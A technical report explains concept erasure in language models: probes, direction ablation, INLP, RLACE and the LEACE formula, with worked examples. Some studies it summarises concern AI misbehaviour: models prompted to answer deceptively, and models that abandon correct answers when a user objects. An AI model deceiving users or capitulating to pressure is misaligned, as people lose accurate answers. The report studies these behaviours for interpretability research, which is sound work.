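# Concept erasure with LEACE as a test of whether a neural network can reach and use a concept

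## Decodable, reachable and used: three different claims about a concept

Concept erasure is a technique for finding out what a neural network does with the information inside it. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, edits the network's internal state so that a simple classifier can no longer recover that property, and checks whether the output changes. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a formula for the editing step. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced it, proves that after the edit no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess. The interpretation of the network's output after the edit is much less settled. A concept can be present in a network's state without the later layers responding to it. Later layers can also be able to respond to a concept without relying on it. Experiments meant to distinguish these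 cases do not all test the same thing.

### Activations, directions and edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and transforms those lists layer by layer. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*, a vector h. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, it has 768 entries. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace this vector but add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running sum, known as the *residual stream*, as

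hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

h₀ is the token's starting vector, Attnₖ is what layer k's attention part adds after drawing on other positions in the text, and MLPₖ is what the layer's feed-forward part adds after working on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, so information can remain in the stream long after the last computation that used it.

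A *direction* is a vector v of length one in the same space. The projection of h on v is the number v·h, which measures how far the activation lies along v. A *concept*, written Z, is a labelled property of the input. The simplest way for a network to store a concept is along a direction on which, say, nouns score high and other words low. Two statistics describe this arrangement. A class mean is the average activation over all tokens that share a label. Covariance measures whether a coordinate and a label rise and fall together. Suppose half the tokens are nouns, labelled 1, and the rest are labelled 0. If nouns average 3 on some coordinate and the other tokens average 1, the covariance is 0.5. It is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

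A *linear probe* predicts Z from h with the formula g(Wh + b), where g turns the raw score Wh + b into a prediction. The probe is separate from the network, which stays frozen while the researcher fits W and b to labelled activations.

To *edit* an activation h, the researcher stops the forward pass (one run from input to output) at a chosen layer and position, replaces h with a changed vector, and lets the remaining layers run on it. The weights don't change. Replacing h with h − (v·h)v projects out the direction v, which sets the coordinate along v to zero. Replacing h with h + (p − v·h)v sets that coordinate to a chosen value p and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In *activation patching*, the new value comes from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing an activation while the model runs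 on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then substituting it during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, the patched component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

### What a probe's success leaves open

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, constructed a simple case. They trained a network to tell whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings, always after the first character, so it did not affect the correct answer. After training, they fitted a probe to the network's string vectors, and it detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance.

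Training did not reward the network for keeping track of c, but some information about the letter still reached the final vector. When the network had fewer hidden units, probe accuracy fell while task accuracy held steady, so spare capacity seems to be part of the explanation.

The same thing happened with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and they did about as well on models whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of that accuracy came from the models' pretrained word vectors; when the models started with random vectors, it dropped to a little over 60%. Even high probe accuracy shows only that an outside classifier can extract a concept, not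 whether the network's own later layers do. These probes had a hidden layer, so they were not linear, but a linear probe would have the same limitation.

### Three claims and the operations that test them

A concept is **decodable** if a probe outside the network can predict it from the activation. This is tested by fitting the probe and scoring it on held-out activations. As *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) notes, decodability is a claim about the activation alone. A failed linear probe does not show that the concept is absent, because the structure may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. For example, if a concept were true whenever two coordinates had the same sign, both classes could have the same mean and every linear classifier would fail, even though the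 pattern would be obvious on a plot.

A concept is **reachable** if changing the activation along the concept's direction, by an amount that occurs naturally, can change the network's output. The test is to replace the value along that direction with another value the concept takes, such as giving a noun's activation the average value for verbs, and see whether the output changes. The change must be of a natural size because a large enough push along an arbitrary direction will often disturb a network, whatever the direction encodes.

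A decodable concept can be unreachable for a simple algebraic reason. The hidden units of an MLP block affect the rest of the network only through one matrix, which in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 numbers to 768. As Makelov and colleagues note, this matrix must therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, to zero. A concept that lay wholly within those dimensions could be perfectly decodable, but no edit to it would change an output. The condition is stricter in the residual stream, where every later attention block, every later MLP and the final readout would all have to be insensitive to the direction.

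The test can also fail because it pushes along the wrong direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested whether a direction that is good for reading a concept is also good for writing it, by adding multiples of a probe's direction at a single site. In some settings, the output did not respond at any strength tried. This suggests that the probe's direction is a poor one for writing the concept in those settings, but the network may still respond to the concept along another direction.

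A concept is **used** if its natural variation at that place affects the output on the inputs tested. The test is to edit the activation so that it no longer varies with the concept, then check whether the output changes. *LEACE* acknowledges that the meaning of "use" is often vague and gives only a necessary condition, that the network's outputs carry significant information about the concept.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran the removal test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe identified fine-grained part of speech with nearly 90% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%.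 Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%, so the size of the edit explains some of the drop. The difference between 56.5% and 12.3% is the evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same reasoning to verb agreement and found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of singular and plural.

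The definition of "used" specifies a place in the network, a set of inputs and a measured output because the result can depend on each. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so their null result holds for one place in the network. It also holds for one kind of input. When they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for random removal. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the measured output was that of the component that predicts direction. Neither removing nor imposing certain data-quality concepts changed it, although the concepts were reliably decodable.

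A used concept is also reachable, because if removing the concept's natural variation changes the output, then some change of natural size along the concept does too. But a reachable concept may be unused. Suppose a later layer responds to the tense direction only in questions. On a test set of statements, removing tense doesn't change the output, so tense is unused there. It is still reachable, because swapping past for present in a question would change the output.

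"Reachable" is this report's own term, as the literature has no settled word for the idea. It does have several terms for concepts that are decodable but seem to do nothing. Ravichander and colleagues call such properties "incidentally encoded", and *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls them "epiphenomenal". Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes representations that looked "causally inert" until a more thorough removal showed that most of the task depended on them. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, conclude that their model "encodes depth but does not use it", where depth is the number of brackets still open at a given point.

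These labels mostly don't distinguish unused concepts from unreachable ones, and the bracket study shows how much a single label can obscure. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task, whereas blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues edited the inputs to the attention computation directly, they found that the directions for depth and distance helped set up that link, so "not used" was true only of the edit to the residual stream.

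### Response and supply

Reach has a second sense that is easy to confuse with the first. In the main sense, the question is whether later layers respond when the activation moves along a direction. One can also ask whether earlier layers ever produce any movement along it. Makelov and colleagues separate the two with a network of three hidden units. It takes in a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is just x again. Let x be −1 or 1, equally often, and apply the three operations to each unit in turn:

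| Hidden unit | Can a probe recover x from it? | Set it to 1 when x = −1 | Replace it with its average, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | output stays −1 | no output changes |
| h₂ | no | output becomes 1 | no output changes |
| h₃ | yes | output becomes 1 | every output becomes 0 |

Makelov and colleagues call h₁ *causally disconnected*, meaning that no value written there changes the output. They call h₂ *dormant*, meaning that swapping its values between real inputs makes practically no difference to the output, but some other value would change it a lot. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. A probe with access to the whole activation would show that x is decodable, but not that one of its two copies has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues warn that these labels depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the hidden layer of this toy network, a mixture of h₁ and h₂ can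 take over the role of h₃.

The unit h₂ shows why the definition of reachable requires changes of a natural amount. h₂ is 0 on every input, but setting it to 1 produces exactly the output that a real change in x would have produced, so a careless experimenter would conclude that h₂ carries x. Later computation responds to h₂, which makes it reachable in the main sense taken alone. It fails the full definition because earlier computation never makes it vary, so there is no natural amount by which to change it.

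Erasure also depends on supply, because it can only remove variation that exists. In the last column of the table, h₁ and h₂ give the same null result for different reasons. At h₁ the edit removed a full copy of x and the output did not change, so the network does not depend on that copy. At h₂ the edit left the activation unchanged, so the null result is no evidence about the network. Trained networks seldom have a direction with no variation, but the variation can be very small. If erasing a concept shifts activations by a hundredth of their usual spread, an unchanged output is little more informative than running the network twice without an edit. A null result should therefore be reported with the amount of variation the edit removed. Even then, erasure alone cannot show whether later layers were unable to respond or just did not respond on those inputs. Distinguishing these cases also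 requires an insertion.

### Three views of the right intervention

Researchers disagree about which edit is enough to show that a network uses a concept. One approach is to delete the direction that best separates the concept's values and treat a change in behaviour as a sign of use. Another, the approach behind *LEACE*, is to erase every linear trace of the concept, because a network that has lost one direction may still have the concept available along others. A third is to swap the concept's value for a different one. *LIBERTy* (2026) treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, because they can change from one value to another but have no state that counts as absent.

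## The case for deleting a single direction

Direction ablation is the simplest edit for testing whether a network uses a concept. A researcher picks one unit vector v that seems to carry the concept and replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Because v has length one, v·h′ = v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0. For example, let h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along v is 3, so the edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). The edit changes both entries but removes only the activation's component along one direction, v.

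After the edit every input has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that coordinate to tell inputs apart. Any other constant would do this as well as zero. The usual alternative is the coordinate's average over a dataset, μ:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + μv

Setting the coordinate to zero removes the same information as setting it to its mean, but moves the activation further unless the mean is zero. If the coordinate has mean μ and standard deviation s, the average squared change is s² + μ² when it is set to zero and s² when it is set to the mean, which is the minimum for any constant. If the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is 20 standard deviations from the mean, and the output might change for that reason alone. Fabien, in a post for the auditing organisation SaferAI about gender in the language model GPT-J, used the median instead, which a few extreme activations can't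 distort. Setting the coordinate to zero is still common, and all three 2026 studies described below do it.

### Choosing the direction

The most direct choice of v is the difference between the class means, m₁ − m₀, scaled to length one. Another is the weight vector of a linear probe. The two are related, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how for regression probes. They describe activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. On each axis the probe's weight is

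w = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights, zero in ordinary regression. With no penalty, dividing by the variance can give a nearly constant axis an enormous weight. An axis with variance 100 and covariance 5 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10. If λ/n is 1, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to about 0.001. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a two-class label, the vector of covariances points along m₁ − m₀, so a heavily penalised regression probe ends up at the difference of means.

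Emneby and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, using people's birth years. They swapped the coordinate along v between two people and compared the birth decade the model then predicted for the first with the second person's real one. The squared error was 13.7 when v came from an unpenalised probe, the same as with no edit, and 7.1 when it came from a penalised one. The variance along the unpenalised direction was 0.02, against 3.83 along the penalised one, so deleting the unpenalised direction would have removed almost nothing. The penalty has to be chosen carefully because the error rose again when it was too large.

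The method used to find the direction sometimes hardly matters. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of finding a direction for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The difference of means and the weights of a logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The lowest similarity between any two methods was 0.73. But Fabien found that, for gender in GPT-J, the probe's direction poorly captured the information the model used.

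### Why the edit often covers every layer

If a researcher deletes v from the residual stream after layer k and nowhere else, the coordinate one layer later is

v·hₖ₊₁ = v·Attnₖ₊₁ + v·MLPₖ₊₁

Layer k + 1 may recompute the concept from the rest of the activation, or its attention part may copy it from another token. Either would restore the coordinate along v, so the output may not change even though the network depends on that coordinate. To prevent this, researchers often project v out at every layer. Because projection is linear, this is the same as removing the v component from the token's starting vector and from everything the layers add to it.

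Deleting v at every layer makes it harder to tell where the network is sensitive to it. A vector fitted at layer 40 may represent something else at layer 5, and the edit deletes that too. Fabien found that the gender directions at different layers of GPT-J could have low cosine similarity. If the output changes, the network was sensitive to v at some layer, but not necessarily the one where the researcher found it. Deleting v at a single layer gives a more local result but may miss a real dependence.

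### What recommends it

Direction ablation needs little data. Computing a difference of means takes only two averages, whereas fitting a regression probe also requires accounting for how thousands of coordinates vary together. Tigges and colleagues found one version of their sentiment direction by splitting the activations of 60 adjectives into two clusters. To test it, they took the tokens in ordinary web text with the most extreme scores along the direction and had GPT-4 label them positive or negative. The direction classified these tokens with 78% accuracy.

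Deleting a single direction also tests a specific claim, because the researcher must choose a vector before seeing the effect of removing it. The researcher can narrow the claim further to particular token positions, as Tigges and colleagues did with Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. They used film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than 1%. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19. So most of what the commas contributed to these answers seems to have been along that one direction.

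They had trained v on simpler, templated sentences so that swapping its coordinate between inputs would change the model's answer. That makes it less surprising that deleting v had some effect, but v had not been trained on the film reviews.

The third advantage is that deleting random directions provides a simple control for the disturbance that any deletion causes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used this control for 472 pairs of a concept and a model. In every pair, deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between the concept's classes more than deleting any of ten random directions did. This result is about the model's activations, not its behaviour, but the same control works for both.

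However, comparing v with random directions can make v look more important than it is. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/d of the total variance on average, and a direction chosen to separate two classes usually accounts for much more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that, across five sets of activations, learned directions accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while the averages for random directions were 0.049% to 0.259%. Even the smallest learned share was more than six times the largest random average, so deleting a random direction changed the activations much less.

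That study also deleted a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and probe performance stayed largely unchanged. This is probably a fairer control than deleting a uniformly random direction. The difference in means between two arbitrary groups tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot, so deleting it changes the activations more.

### Three tests from 2026

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied why Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks for clarification when it could answer. He tested the model on 100 everyday requests, such as one for help comforting a friend whose father has just died. A panel of language models judged 42 of the original responses to be "derails", nearly always clarifying questions. Using half the requests, Jalal-Kamali computed the mean activation for derails minus the mean for the other responses, at layer 40, just before the model began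 to write. He then deleted the direction of this difference at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, and repeated the experiment with the halves swapped.

Derails fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in the first run and from 23 to 5 in the second. In the first, 14 responses stopped being derails and 2 became derails; in the second, 18 stopped and none started. Deleting a random direction left 19 derails in the first run and 23 in the second. It changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so the control edit affected the text but barely changed the number of derails. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction as equal in norm, but this is true of any direction in the formula, where v always has length one. The random direction may still have carried much less variance than the derail direction.

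The difference of means gave similar directions on the two halves of the data, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Penalised regression on the same halves gave directions with a similarity of only 0.29, although they separated derails from answers about equally well. With 50 examples and 8,192 dimensions, the difference of means was much more stable.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, deleted a direction for truth, v, from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements, to which it replied "True" or "False". They obtained v by regressing activations on two labels, whether the statement was true and whether it was phrased as a negation, and keeping the part associated with truth. Projecting v out at layer 20 alone flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, averaged over five samples of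 600 statements.

The control, which flipped 0.7%, removed 16 random features from a sparse autoencoder rather than a random direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Most randomly chosen features are inactive on a given statement, so removing them changes very little, which makes 0.7% an easy figure to beat.

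A better comparison, between two other sets of 16 features, shows that the size of an edit doesn't determine its effect. The first set contained the features best aligned with v. The second contained features that ranked highly both for alignment with v and for how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing the first set took away 13.9% of the activation's length and flipped 6.8% of answers, while removing the second took away only 5.7% of the length and flipped 12.1% of answers.

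On 800 statements, removing the more effective set changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True 710 times, which explains some of the imbalance, but about 12% of True answers flipped, compared with 4% of False ones. An edit that pushes every activation towards False could produce this pattern even if the model did not depend on differences between statements. Deleting v by setting its coordinate to zero could cause a similar push, which might account for part of the 18.1%. Setting the coordinate to its mean instead would keep it at its usual level and help show whether the flips come from such a push or from losing the differences between statements.

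Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The model answered a trivia question, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model answered again. They registered their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data. To find v, they took questions on which the model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes kept its correct answer, computed the difference in means within each question, and averaged the differences. Comparing within questions keeps v from merely separating hard questions from easy ones.

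Before deleting a direction, they tested how well it predicted capitulation on questions left out of the fit. The score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher along v than a randomly chosen firm answer, so guessing gives 0.5. A direction had to reach 0.70 and also beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. They deleted two directions that passed and, as a negative control, one that failed. Each deletion covered every layer, at three points within the layer, and they measured its effect on a separate set of questions:

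| Model | AUROC of v | Questions | Capitulation before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (rejected) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Only Qwen2.5-7B capitulated detectably less, by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil take the null result for the rejected direction as evidence that the edit does not disturb models in some generic way. The control is useful because this direction beat its shuffled-label comparison, and a less careful study could have reported it as a discovery. But the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The control comes from a different model, and deleting a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a more direct test. The interval for the smaller Qwen model also includes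 a drop of 4.8 points, so the same effect could be present there. The Llama result is a firmer null because its interval excludes an effect of that size.

### What a positive result supports

If deleting v changes the output and comparable deletions don't, the output is sensitive to the coordinate v·h. We need more evidence to call that coordinate "truth" or "capitulation", because the deletion also removes anything else that varies along v. This likely applies to Jalal-Kamali's derail direction. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, could predict from the same prompts which ones would lead to derails. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 87% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the derail direction may therefore encode how ambiguous a request is. Ambiguity could well be what prompts the model to ask for clarification, but the deletion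 would have the same effect whether the direction encoded ambiguity or the derail itself.

Some derails and about three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's capitulations survived the deletion, which is also hard to interpret. These responses may have other causes, or deleting one direction may not have removed the concept. An effect on one task also does not guarantee an effect on related ones. Fabien later reported that deleting the gender direction, which had worked on simple test sentences, did not consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks.

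## How LEACE removes every linear trace of a concept

LEACE uses a formula to remove every linear trace of a concept, a process called linear erasure. Earlier methods searched for the directions to remove, which was slow and removed more than necessary.

### Repeated deletion and an adversarial game

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. The algorithm is a loop:

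1. Fit a linear classifier with weights W that predicts the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, so that this classifier can no longer tell them apart.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected activations and repeat until it does no better than guessing the most common label.

For a two-class concept, each round is a direction ablation in which v comes from the latest probe. Every new probe is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, an older set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the most male-associated words from the most female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

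INLP's drawback is the number of dimensions it removes. Elazar and colleagues used it for the removals in *Amnesic Probing*. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An edit as large as INLP's may change the output for reasons that have nothing to do with part of speech.

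INLP needs so many rounds because the best direction for reading a concept is often the wrong one to delete. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Let S and N be independent random numbers, let the label be whether S is positive, and let the activation be (S + aN, N), where a is a fixed number. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S exactly, so the first probe points along (1, −a). Deleting that direction leaves the combination a(S + aN) + N, which still depends on S unless a is zero. A second round deletes this too, leaving nothing of the activation. A single edit from (S + aN, N) to (aN, N) would have removed S and kept N.

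Jin and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds does not measure how many directions a network uses for a concept. In their example, the label always depends on one number, but the count rises from one to two when a is nonzero. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from their experiments that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, but the number of rounds alone can't support that inference.

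*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) replaced the loop with an adversarial game, RLACE. The game sets a linear predictor with weights θ against a projection matrix P that removes k directions. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the objective as

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

where xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label and ℓ the prediction loss. Training takes some gradient steps that lower the loss by changing θ, then some that raise it by changing P, and alternates between the two. Projection matrices make this awkward, because the average of two of them is usually not a projection matrix. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the averages, called the Fantope, and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

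How fully RLACE erases a concept depends on how well this optimisation works. *LEACE* compared the three methods at removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but took about a hundred times as long.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed a simpler method, Mean Projection, which deletes only the direction between the two class means. One projection removed gender information from word vectors about as well as INLP's 35 rounds, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. The central theorem of *LEACE* explains why this worked.

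### Equal class means defeat every linear probe

Let x be an activation with mean μ, and let a linear probe output Wx + b. A loss function L compares this output with the true concept label Z. *LEACE* covers all losses that are convex in the output, including squared error and the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. The activations *linearly guard* Z if, for every such loss, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant output.

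The theorem states that activations linearly guard Z exactly when every class has the same mean. To prove that equal means are enough, take the inputs in one class z. A convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function, a fact called Jensen's inequality, so

average of L(Wx + b, z) within the class ≥ L(Wm + b, z)

where m is the class mean. If every class has mean μ, we can replace m with μ in each class. Averaging over the classes then gives

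E[L(Wx + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(Wμ + b, Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that outputs Wμ + b for every input. Since that output is constant, the best constant prediction has an equal or lower loss. The argument holds for any W and b, so it applies to every linear probe, including one trained later.

Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant prediction, every class must have the same mean. This is easiest to see for logistic regression with two classes, labelled Z = 0 and Z = 1. The probe predicts a probability q(x), and the derivative of its average loss with respect to its weights is E[(q(x) − Z)x]. The best constant prediction is p, the share of inputs labelled 1. If no linear probe beats it, the derivative must be zero there, since otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. So E[(p − Z)x] = 0, or E[Zx] = pμ, where μ is the mean of all inputs. But E[Zx] is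 also p times the mean of class 1, so that mean must equal μ, and so must the mean of class 0. *LEACE* proves the same for any number of classes.

Equal means are in turn equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the activation. For labels 0 and 1,

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

as EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind LEACE, shows in a post about a variant of the method. This is a vector with one entry per coordinate. With k classes, Z becomes a list of k indicators, one for each class, and the covariance becomes a matrix with k columns.

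"Better than a constant" here means a lower loss, and a linear classifier can still beat a constant on accuracy. Suppose the inputs are split evenly between classes A and B, and each activation is a single number. In class A it is 1 90% of the time and −9 otherwise. In class B it is −1 90% of the time and 9 otherwise. Both means are zero, so logistic regression fitted to these data gives every input a probability of one half. Yet the rule "positive means A" is right 90% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores may still rank the classes after erasure, as measured by AUROC, although training a probe to minimise a loss such as logistic regression's won't produce them. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding by accuracy, and equal class means don't guarantee that stricter condition.

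### The smallest edit that erases

LEACE is an affine edit, which means that it has the form r(x) = Px + b for some matrix P and vector b. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so

Cov(Px + b, Z) = P·Cov(x, Z)

The edit therefore erases Z exactly when P maps the covariance with Z to zero. For a two-class concept, this covariance is a single vector, c, and the condition is Pc = 0. For k classes, the covariance has k columns, and P must map them all to zero. Each input's class indicators sum to one, so the columns sum to zero and at most k − 1 of them are independent. This is why erasing 18 parts of speech removed only 17 dimensions.

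Mean Projection satisfies the condition because c points along the difference in means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) also satisfies it, and extends the idea to more classes by projecting out every direction in the covariance matrix. A single round of INLP usually doesn't, because deleting the probe's unit direction v leaves a covariance of c − (v·c)v, which is zero only if v is parallel to c.

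Many matrices map c to zero, including the zero matrix. LEACE is the choice of P and b that minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖². For a two-class concept, we can derive it with ordinary regression. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, and assume it is invertible.

1. Let w = S⁻¹c. These are the weights of a least-squares regression that predicts Z from x. The probe's score, measured from its mean, is s = w·(x − μ).
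2. Take any other linear score, u·x. Its covariance with s is u·Sw = u·c, which is also its covariance with Z. So a linear score is uncorrelated with Z exactly when it is uncorrelated with s.
3. Each coordinate of the edited activation must be uncorrelated with Z, and hence with s. The closest such replacement for a coordinate is what remains after regressing that coordinate on s and subtracting the prediction.
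4. The covariance of x with s is Sw = c, and the variance of s is w·Sw = w·c. The regression slopes are therefore c/(w·c).

Subtracting the predictions gives the LEACE formula for a two-class concept:

r(x) = x − c [w·(x − μ)] / (w·c), where w = S⁻¹c

or, without the abbreviation w,

r(x) = x − c [cᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀS⁻¹c]

The edit moves x only along c, the direction between the class means, by an amount that depends on the probe's score. LEACE therefore uses w to read the concept and c to remove it, whereas direction ablation uses one vector for both. Because the formula subtracts μ before computing the score, the edit leaves the average activation unchanged. Any further constant shift would add its squared length to the mean squared distance between the original and edited activations.

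Step 3 finds the best edit for each coordinate separately, so the same formula remains optimal if some coordinates count more than others. *LEACE* proves that the formula is optimal for every squared distance that comes from an inner product. A researcher who suspects that the network is more sensitive to some directions therefore doesn't need a different eraser.

For any number of classes, *LEACE* writes the edit as

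r(x) = x − Q⁺ΠQ(x − μ)

Q is the whitening matrix S^(−1/2), Q⁺ reverses it, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Q·Cov(x, Z). Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and then *whitens* the activation, converting it to coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance one. Π picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the concept. Q⁺ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from x. Whitening makes the projection optimal because the remaining whitened coordinates are uncorrelated with the removed part, so they can't help reconstruct it. If S has no inverse, Q is a pseudoinverse, and the edit changes nothing along directions in which the fitting data did not vary.

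The resulting matrix P is a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It is usually an *oblique* projection, which moves points at a slant to the subspace where they land instead of at a right angle. Although the nearest point in any given subspace lies at a right angle, the condition Pc = 0 fixes only the direction that P must remove, not the subspace where the points land. LEACE uses a subspace that lies closer to the data on average.

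The two projections coincide when w and c are parallel. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that they coincide for activations with mean zero, variance one in every direction and no correlations. S is then the identity matrix, w equals c, and LEACE is the same as deleting the difference-in-means direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions unless a researcher whitens them first.

### A two-coordinate example

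Let Z be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let activations have two coordinates. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

Across both classes, x₁ has variance 2, because the gap between the means adds 1 to the variance within each class. The second coordinate still has variance 1, and the covariance between the two is still 0.8. The ingredients of the formula are

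c = (1, 0)

S = [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

w = S⁻¹c = (1, −0.8)/1.36

where the semicolon separates the rows of S. The probe gives x₂ a negative weight even though x₂ has the same mean in both classes and so reveals nothing about Z by itself. It is useful to the probe because it shares noise with x₁, and subtracting 0.8x₂ cancels most of that noise.

Here μ is zero and w·c is 1/1.36, so the factor of 1.36 cancels:

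r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (1, 0)(x₁ − 0.8x₂) = (0.8x₂, x₂)

LEACE replaces x₁ with the value that x₂ predicts for it. For example, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1), and so does (0, 1). Both classes now have mean (0, 0), so no linear probe can beat a constant. The mean squared change is

E[(x₁ − 0.8x₂)²] = 2 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 1.36

Setting x₁ to zero would also equalise the means, at a cost of 2.

The whitening route gives the same answer. The quantity x₁ − 0.8x₂ is uncorrelated with x₂ and contains all the covariance with Z. Dividing it by √1.36 gives it a variance of one, so the quotient and x₂ are whitened coordinates. LEACE sets the quotient to zero and converts back to the original coordinates. Whitening with S^(−1/2) would produce different coordinates, but any two sets of whitened coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection, which does not affect the edit. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond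 Expert Views* (2026), for instance, whitens with the Cholesky factor of S.

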